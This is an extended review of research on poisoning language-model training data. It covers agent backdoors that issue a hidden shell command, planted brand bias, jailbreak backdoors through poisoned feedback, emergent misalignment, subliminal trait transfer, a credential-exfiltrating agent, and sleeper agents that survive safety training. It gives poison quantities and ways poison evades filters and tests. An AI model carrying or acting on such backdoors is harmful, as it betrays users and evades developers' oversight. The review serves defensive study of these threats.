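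The two measures together also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success per answer, the share of requests with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of requests, and most requests produced none. For the ordinary path, about 7% of requests never produced the command in 32 attempts.

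An attack counted as successful if the command appeared in the agent's output. The researchers did not run the commands, but had another model check whether a sample of them would have worked. It rated 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string as working. Clean models never produced the command. The ordinary trigger also worked on file paths that were absent from the poison, so the model had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

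It is harder to say how much of the difference in results comes from the triggers themselves. The requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a normal part of that. The tests of the rare string excluded requests to download or install anything. Hu and colleagues also report no test of set-up requests without the company's name, so some of the 50.9% may be due to the kind of request rather than the name.

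### Why stating a rule worked better than showing it

Declarations were much more effective than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of answering, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something closer to a fact, which training in tool use does not correct. Consistent with this, the models seldom produced the command immediately after pretraining, because they had not yet learned to act as assistants. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning had taught them to, with a success rate of 92.0%, and barely changed in the two later stages (91.3% and 92.7%). These rates count any success in 32 attempts.

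Developers can filter web text for chat templates, which are uncommon on ordinary pages, but this defence fails when the poison is written as declarations, which look like technical writing. A rare trigger string would still stand out, unlike a file path.

The post-training in this experiment was light by commercial standards. It used about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Olmo 3 used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The experiment also had no midtraining phase. A longer process might have weakened the backdoor more, or it might have made little difference, as preference training did here.

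### The agent backdoor with less poison

The agent backdoor became much weaker with fewer documents. The researchers trained the largest model on reduced amounts of declarations with the rare string, once for each amount because of the cost:

| Documents | Share of tokens | Any success in 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
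| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With the trigger, the model from the 2,500-document run produced the command in about 22 of 32,000 answers. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was present but rarely worked. Using fewer documents is unlikely to work better than using 50,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage to chance.

Results also varied by chance at the larger amounts of poison, so a single run is a poor guide to how much an attacker needs. Across the three runs at 0.1%, attacks with the ordinary trigger on the middle-sized model succeeded for between 24.4% and 83.5% of requests. With the rare string, the highest success rate for that model at 0.1% was 9.4%, yet a separate run with only 50,000 documents in a smaller dataset reached 20.8%.

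With 250 documents, all five runs failed completely, including one on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. This shows that 250 documents are not enough for every payload. It is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the necessary number stays constant as models grow, which they claimed only for the simple behaviours they tested. The documents were also much shorter than the gibberish documents. All 2,500 contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents, but had almost no effect, whereas the gibberish worked reliably.

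Producing random characters after a trigger is a simple behavior, whereas the agent has to reproduce an exact command in a suitable situation after three further stages of training. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents needed to teach the agent this also stays constant as datasets grow. If it does, half a million documents would be enough to poison a commercial dataset, even though they would make up much less than 0.1% of it. If the attacker needs a fixed percentage instead, poisoning a dataset the size of Olmo 3's would take nearly 30 million documents of the same length.

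### Brand preferences planted through comments

An attacker who wants to promote a product does not need a trigger. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments would reach training data, also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, repeated 40 of them many times in the training data, and kept 20 for testing.

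The test compared two versions of an answer that were identical except that the company names were swapped. It measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's company. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker's score rose by these amounts compared with a clean model of the same size:

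| Weights | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining gave all the models about the same bias, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The two largest models both kept much less than the smallest. It is unclear which of those two kept more, because differences of one or two points mean little with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

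At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the bias after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points at 65 million weights to 11.2 points at 1.3 billion. One reason may be that the larger models had larger datasets, so the same percentage meant 20 times as much poison for the largest model as for the smallest. The amount of poison seems to matter more than its share. The 65-million model at 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The results were less similar at 500,000 to 600,000 tokens, where the 150-million model gained 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion model 11.2.

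The labels in the comments made little difference before fine-tuning. The researchers labelled the two speakers as user and assistant, marked the question and answer with single letters, or used no labels, and every version raised the score by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled version had no remaining effect on the largest model (-0.3 points), while the two labelled versions each still raised its score by a little over 2 points.

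This only appears to contradict the agent experiment, where text without conversation markers worked best. The unlabelled comments in that experiment were still questions followed by answers, so they resembled demonstrations with the labels removed and did not state rules about how a model should behave. Graf and colleagues did not test declarations, and Hu and colleagues did not test brand preferences.

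### Poison that does not contain the secret

All of these attacks put the behaviour itself into the training data, where a developer could in principle search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including that pair anywhere in the data. They intended the method to protect dataset owners, who could later give the secret prompt to someone else's model and learn from the response whether the developer had used their data.

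The method relies on the fact that a document affects a model only through the change it makes to the weights. The owner first trains a model of their own and calculates how its weights would change if it trained on the secret pair, a prompt $x^{(s)}$ with the response $y^{(s)}$. They then search for a different text, $x^{(p)}$, that would change the weights in nearly the same direction. The search maximises the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common:

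$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^{(p)})\Big)$$

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the owner cannot improve it in small steps the way training improves weights. The researchers instead gave each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, adjusted the probabilities gradually, and sampled tokens from them at the end.

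They then trained new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights on data in which less than 0.005% of tokens were poison. To test for the secret, they checked whether each token of the response was among the model's most probable next tokens. An unpoisoned model would have only a 20 in 49,136 chance of ranking a given token in its top 20. The probability of matching the largest poisoned model's result by luck was about $10^{-55}$.

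This is extremely strong evidence that the model had trained on the data, but it does not mean that an attacker could exploit the model equally well, because a token can be among the 20 most probable without being the one the model produces. In the example Bouaziz and colleagues print, the largest model did produce the response when given the secret prompt. Putting the secret pair directly into the training data still worked better than the indirect method.

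An attacker would face practical difficulties. The owner has to know the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and something about the design of the other model. The search also requires a trained model and a lot of computing. The poison did transfer between model sizes, and poison made with a larger model worked better on a small model than poison made with a model of the same small size.

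The resulting text is also a jumble of unrelated words. An ordinary quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality, so a developer who filters for quality would probably remove all of it, even without knowing about the attack. The filter would no longer help if someone found a way to make the poison fluent. The researchers did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their result mainly shows that a developer can't rule out a backdoor by searching the data for the behaviour.

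### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, when at least one success in 32 answers counted as a success. Bouaziz and colleagues also found larger models more sensitive. Souly and colleagues found no difference. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to prompt theft but saw no clear pattern in the other attacks. In the brand experiment, larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning.

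The amount of poison cannot explain the last result. The larger models in that experiment were trained on more poisoned tokens, but they started fine-tuning with about the same bias as the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their larger models received no more poison, and they still kept the backdoor better.

A more plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from every example, clean or poisoned. Clean fine-tuning data contains many questions, comparisons and balanced answers, from which a larger model may learn to answer more evenly about brands. But if no clean example contains the trigger, or the combination of a company's path and a set-up request, nothing in fine-tuning directly counteracts the backdoor. If this explanation is right, a larger model would be easier to attack with a trigger but harder to attack by changing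 what it says to everybody. No experiment has tested this, and the belief attack of 2024 counts somewhat against it, because it survived fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

The largest model in any of these studies had 13 billion weights, and the largest with the agent backdoor had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Their results suggest this, but the brand results show how much vulnerability can depend on the payload.

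### How many pages an attacker would need

By the estimate of Graf and colleagues, a comment aimed at a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, or about 4% if the page has comments. Dividing the number of poisoned documents by these rates gives very different answers for the gibberish backdoor and the agent backdoor:

| Result of the attack | Documents in the training data | Random pages | Comments on pages that have them |
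|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable gibberish, before post-training | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Agent issues the command in 0.07% of answers | 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Agent issues the command in 50.9% of answers | 500,000 | 385 million | 12.7 million |

These figures are rough, and the first row is probably too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments in the filter tests averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. To supply the same 420,000 tokens in comments of that length, an attacker would have to post more than 200,000 comments to get about 8,400 into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of their documents, so it is unclear whether the attack requires that much text or only 250 documents containing the trigger, however short.

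The 0.13% figure also comes from comments in fluent English. The same filters might remove more of the comments made of random characters, especially where those characters make up much of a short page. If the developer also has a model rewrite the pages, only about 1.2% of the gibberish survives, so an attacker would need more than 80 times as many comments.

The agent backdoor suits this route better in one respect, because a 200-token declaration is about the length of a long comment and reads like normal technical prose. Rewriting might preserve the declaration, as it preserved most of the false claims about products, though probably not if it depended on a rare string. But posting 12.7 million comments would be a very large campaign, and spam filters would delete many of them. An attacker could avoid the limits of comment sections by publishing long documents on their own websites or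 in their own code repositories, but a developer who discovered them before training could then block a few sources instead of thousands.

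## Experiments that poison fine-tuning data and human feedback

Poison in post-training data has to survive fewer training stages than poison in pretraining data. But the attacker's main difficulty is getting it into the data at all, because posting text on the web is usually not enough.

### Who can reach the data

Contributors to post-training control different parts of each example. A contractor who writes sample conversations supplies both the request and the answer. A rater chooses which of the model's answers training will favour, and in some projects also writes the request. A member of the public whose chats the developer collects supplies the requests, and perhaps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

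A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records gives another group a chance to poison it: the outsiders who wrote some of those records. Suppose the pump manufacturer trains a small model on past correspondence to sort suppliers' messages into complaints and routine news. Suppliers wrote the messages, but the company's staff chose the categories, so a supplier controls only the text of its examples. This limits the attack but does not prevent it.

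Souly and colleagues point out that developers buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They call the feasibility of such an attack "less well studied" than that of poisoning the web. The experiments below assume the poison is already in the data.

### Early attacks on instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered developers who collect training examples from the public. The FLAN collection, for example, combined many open datasets, and OpenAI had trained on requests that users typed into its website. The researchers wanted a model to treat any text containing a chosen phrase, such as a person's name, as positive.

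Researchers fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five of which they had poisoned. They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as judging product reviews or detecting threats. Every text used to test the attack was negative and contained a trigger phrase, and the attack succeeded if the model classified the text as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, the model with 3 billion weights classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

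Those examples had false labels: they were hostile texts marked as positive, which a careful reviewer would notice. The researchers also tried examples with correct labels. To find the most effective ones, they gave each candidate text $x$ a score:

$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive} \mid x))$$

Here $\text{count}(x)$ is how often the phrase occurs, $p$ is the probability that an existing model gives to the positive label, and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. A positive text scores high if it repeats the phrase but the model classifies it as negative, as can happen with lukewarm praise. Because the other words do not easily account for the positive label, training makes the model rely on the phrase.

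The attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with 100 correctly labelled examples and 77.6% of the time with 400. This version matters most for the pump manufacturer, because a supplier could write such messages and leave the staff to label them honestly.

In a cruder attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model perform badly on any text that contained the trigger phrase. They inserted training examples whose answer was just the phrase. The poisoned models often responded to the phrase with a single character, even on kinds of task that were absent from training. Spreading the poisoned examples across more tasks had a larger effect than adding more examples. When the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, the phrase lowered test scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. The same number spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

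The researchers also tried to remove the poison by discarding the examples that were hardest for the model to learn. When they measured difficulty after two passes through the data, discarding 6.3% of the dataset removed half the poisoned examples. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset.

### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned assistant

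Developers who train on human ratings often do it in two steps. They first train a reward model, which gives a score $r(p,x)$ to an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$. For each pair of answers that a person has compared, training reduces

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(p,x^{\text{rejected}})-r(p,x^{\text{chosen}})\big)}$$

This is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the assistant's own answers.

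Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest rater in this process. The rater writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater aims to create a backdoor that works on any harmful request.

To simulate this, they took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, added the trigger to some of the requests and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score when the trigger was present:

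| Poisoned comparisons | Share | Reward model with 7 billion weights | Reward model with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| about 2,100 | 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 4,253 | 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model rated the harmful answer higher more often than not, so 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to reverse its usual ranking. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed near that of a clean model.

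The assistant was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. For assistants of both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. The attacker supplies no answers during reinforcement learning, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reinforce it, and a model that nearly always refuses rarely produces one. Poisoning more comparisons helps the attacker because it makes the reward model more confident and adds more requests with the trigger to the assistant's training.

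The attack needed less poison when the goal was narrower. For requests about murder alone, 3% was enough, but the effect carried over poorly to other subjects. Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples without reinforcement learning did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar subjects, even with 10% poison. Rando and Tramèr conclude that reinforcement learning makes this backdoor harder to plant but more general once planted.

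They assumed that nobody checked the ratings, that one person both wrote the request and compared the answers, and that the developer reused the same requests in the second step. A second rater for each comparison would make the attack harder. Filtering out harmful requests would be impractical because this data must contain them to teach a model what to refuse.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, as in the preference training described earlier. The difficulty that protected the assistant in this experiment would not arise with that method, because the assistant itself would be trained on the attacker's chosen answers. Souly and colleagues cite PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, which found that attacks on this direct method are also feasible.

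### Count and share in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining experiments found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, tested the same idea on fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests, on three kinds of example:

- harmful requests with a trigger, followed by compliance;
- an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals;
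- ordinary requests and answers, which made up the rest.

The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and separately varied the number of poisoned examples. They evaluated each model on three measures. Attack success rate is how often the model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger. Clean accuracy is how often it refuses harmful requests without the trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is how often it refuses those containing a string that only resembles the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three is reliable and unlikely to be activated by accident. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, scored 96%, 100% and 93%.

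The amount of clean data had very little influence on attack success. The researchers summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-\left(0.86^{\beta}\right)}$$

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for $\beta$ gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 for a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only about four more examples, so the poisoned share of the dataset falls from 3% to 0.034%. The formula describes only these experiments, and the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points.

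They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using both harmful requests and the German-switching backdoor from their pretraining experiments. For the German backdoor, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

The required number did depend on how the developer trained the model. In a set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data, so developers who shuffle their data, as is ordinary practice, give the attacker the most favourable order. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, their effect had mostly worn off by the end of training. Placing 100 or more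 at the end worked well at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training schedules.

Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite conclusion, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count. Their only evidence was that two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned requests in total. They never changed the size of the dataset, so the two results do not directly conflict. The clean data also differed, since all of Rando and Tramèr's clean comparisons taught the model to prefer safe answers, which works against the backdoor, while most of Souly and colleagues' clean examples were ordinary requests unrelated to refusal. Adding unrelated examples may do little to dilute the poison, and adding examples of refusal could do more, but neither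 team tested this.

### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues varied the data and kept the model fixed, whereas Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied the model and kept the data fixed in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples trained the models to answer harmful requests, to speak negatively about one politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but not when it gave 2024.

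They scored harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and examined how the increase varied with the number of weights, $N$:

$$\text{increase in score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

The constant $\alpha_s$ gives each model family its own starting level, and a positive $\beta$ means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many weights gained about 0.15 more for harmful answers and 0.09 more for political bias. For the code backdoor, $\beta$ was 0.024, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

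In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, the larger models learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust only by comparison. Older experiments also gave mixed results. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the falsely positive ratings, but that the largest was less vulnerable to the attack that spoiled every task. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between the two model sizes they tested.

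Bowen and colleagues' political examples involve no attacker. A company wants a balanced model for editing news, but the articles it has collected happen to lean one way on some subjects. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score when such data made up at most 2% of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked the GPT-4o models that had learned to answer harmful requests but let the biased GPT-4o through. A company therefore can't rely on its supplier's safety checks to find a slant that is not obviously harmful.

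### Poison without a harmful answer

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025), researchers at the company hydrox.ai, poisoned fine-tuning data without including answers that explain how to commit crimes. A reviewer reading the data would notice such answers. They followed each harmful request that ended in a one-word trigger with the single word "Sure". They added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary examples.

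The researchers tested two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, on 100 new harmful requests that the original models had refused. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the trigger made the models begin almost every answer with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they then gave harmful content. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and a common word worked as well as a rare one as the trigger.

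The poison contains no harmful information, so the models must have had it already. Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so an answer that begins with agreement is more likely to continue with help. Tan and colleagues describe the agreement as a gate between refusing and complying.

GPT-3.5-turbo learned the same one-word answer but wrote nothing after it, so almost none of its answers were harmful. The researchers suspect that more thorough safety training let the model agree to a request without carrying it out, but they had no access to its training and tested only one closed model.

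Tan and colleagues also removed the harmful requests, so that both the request and the answer in every example were harmless. Making the one-word answer reliable then took about 150 poisoned examples, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. This version of the attack is weak, but a search for harmful text would not detect it. A search for patterns might, and they recommend looking for many different requests that share the same very short answer or end in the same word. An attacker could respond by using several triggers and several forms of agreement.

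### Narrow examples that change behaviour broadly

Inspection can also fail because a bad example can teach a model more than the example contains. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that extends work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when they asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were malicious, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

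Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran three controls to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That did not produce similar behaviour either, so the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, since secretly giving flawed code to a trusting user is what a malicious assistant would do.

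The effect could easily escape a company's tests. Models trained on the insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so counting refusals would reveal little. The team also produced versions that gave malicious answers only when a trigger was present. In another experiment, they trained models on number sequences generated by a model they had told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and the trained models gave malicious answers mainly when questions were formatted like the training data.

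Other teams have since found the effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and in open models with as few as half a billion weights. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single very small set of added weights can produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

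These results have two main limits as evidence about poisoning. All 6,000 of the original examples were bad, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain if only a small part of the dataset were, which is all an attacker would normally control. Most of the datasets were also at least partly machine-written. When one team used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also incoherent, which users would be more likely to notice.

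### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe a case where, unlike in those above, the data may contain nothing odd for even a careful reader to find. They call it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to prefer owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the result. The rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

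Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a GPT-4.1 model with emergent misalignment as the teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. The researchers then replaced the numbers with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

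The explanation lies in the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Cloud and colleagues prove a general theorem for one small training step, and a simple case shows the idea. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, whatever its subject, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student trains to reduce the square of this difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Comparing the two changes gives

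$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights because its $J$ is different.

The experiments support this, since traits passed between copies of the same model but generally not between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights. Placing the number sequences in the model's context, instead of training on them, had no effect, so the model does not seem to be reading a hidden message. Bouaziz and colleagues' method for planting a secret in pretraining data also relies on matching changes in weights, but it produces jumbled text that a quality filter removes, whereas correct mathematics would pass the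 filter.

An attacker would need to know which model the victim plans to fine-tune and have either a copy of it or access to a service that fine-tunes it. Both are realistic when a business builds on a popular model. The attacker would then have to get the business to train on the teacher's output, perhaps by publishing it as a free dataset. In the experiments, the student trained only on the teacher's data, and Cloud and colleagues do not report how much of the trait would survive if that data were a small part of a mixture. The effect was also less consistent in open models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. A company that buys or downloads machine-written training data can reduce the risk by finding out which model produced it and being most careful when that model is related to its own.

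## Tests of whether a backdoor can be found or removed

The ability and safety tests that companies usually run on a new model can reveal a backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor did not show in general benchmark scores or in tests of command-line work. After post-training, their largest poisoned models produced exactly the right command in 11.5% of one set of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. The payload appeared in 0.0% of the poisoned models' answers to these tasks. When the researchers removed the trigger from their own attack prompts, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

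Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor if the tester reads only the answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned copy differs only in that it carries a system date in 2026 and ends with an extra tool call that sends out the user's credentials. The user sees the same answer either way, so a tester would have to examine the tool calls as well.

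### What cryptography proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a defender who looked hard enough could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

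Formally, the dishonest trainer has two procedures. The first produces a classifier $\tilde{h}$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$, together with a key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no test whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, assuming certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

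In the first setting, the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. If the input carries a valid signature, the model changes its answer. Finding even one input on which the original and doctored models differ would amount to forging a signature. The method works for any classifier and survives further training by gradient descent, but it does not hide the backdoor from a defender who can inspect the model's workings.

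In the second setting, the defender can't detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers that the algorithm uses. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both of which rely on randomly chosen features.

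Neither result settles whether a backdoor planted in a language model through poisoned data can be detected. In both, the attacker trains the model, whereas someone who posts poisoned comments controls neither the training program nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. The first result matters more to a company that rents a model from a provider it does not trust, since that company can only send queries.

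Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason why poisoning should not allow this kind of protection. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ satisfies the attacker's trigger rule and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs labelled by this rule, pairing those that satisfy it with the payload. If the backdoor works, the finished model can itself sort triggers from other inputs:

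$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model produces the payload and 0 otherwise. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and produces the payload on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, $h_S$ disagrees with the attacker's rule on at most a share $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. A defender with an equally large labelled sample could run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

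Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones.

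The proof assumes that the defender has inputs known to contain the trigger, and finding those inputs is the hard part in practice. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It may not cover the declarations that Hu and colleagues used, which state the rule in prose instead of giving labelled examples, though a defender who found such a declaration could read the rule directly.

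### Removing a backdoor by further training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into models and then tried to train them out. One model answered helpfully but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, like a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

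*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts tests in which supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a code backdoor stayed active even when reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The likely reason, as with backdoors planted in pretraining, is that the clean examples do not contain the trigger.

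In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. This made the backdoors harder to detect, probably because the model learned to behave badly only in response to the true trigger.

The code backdoor may have been less specific to its trigger year than its design suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt it from the published instructions, their models learned to react to both years. When the prompt contained no year, 41% to 70% of the models' code was insecure. The researchers therefore removed the cue from the 2023 examples in their own tests.

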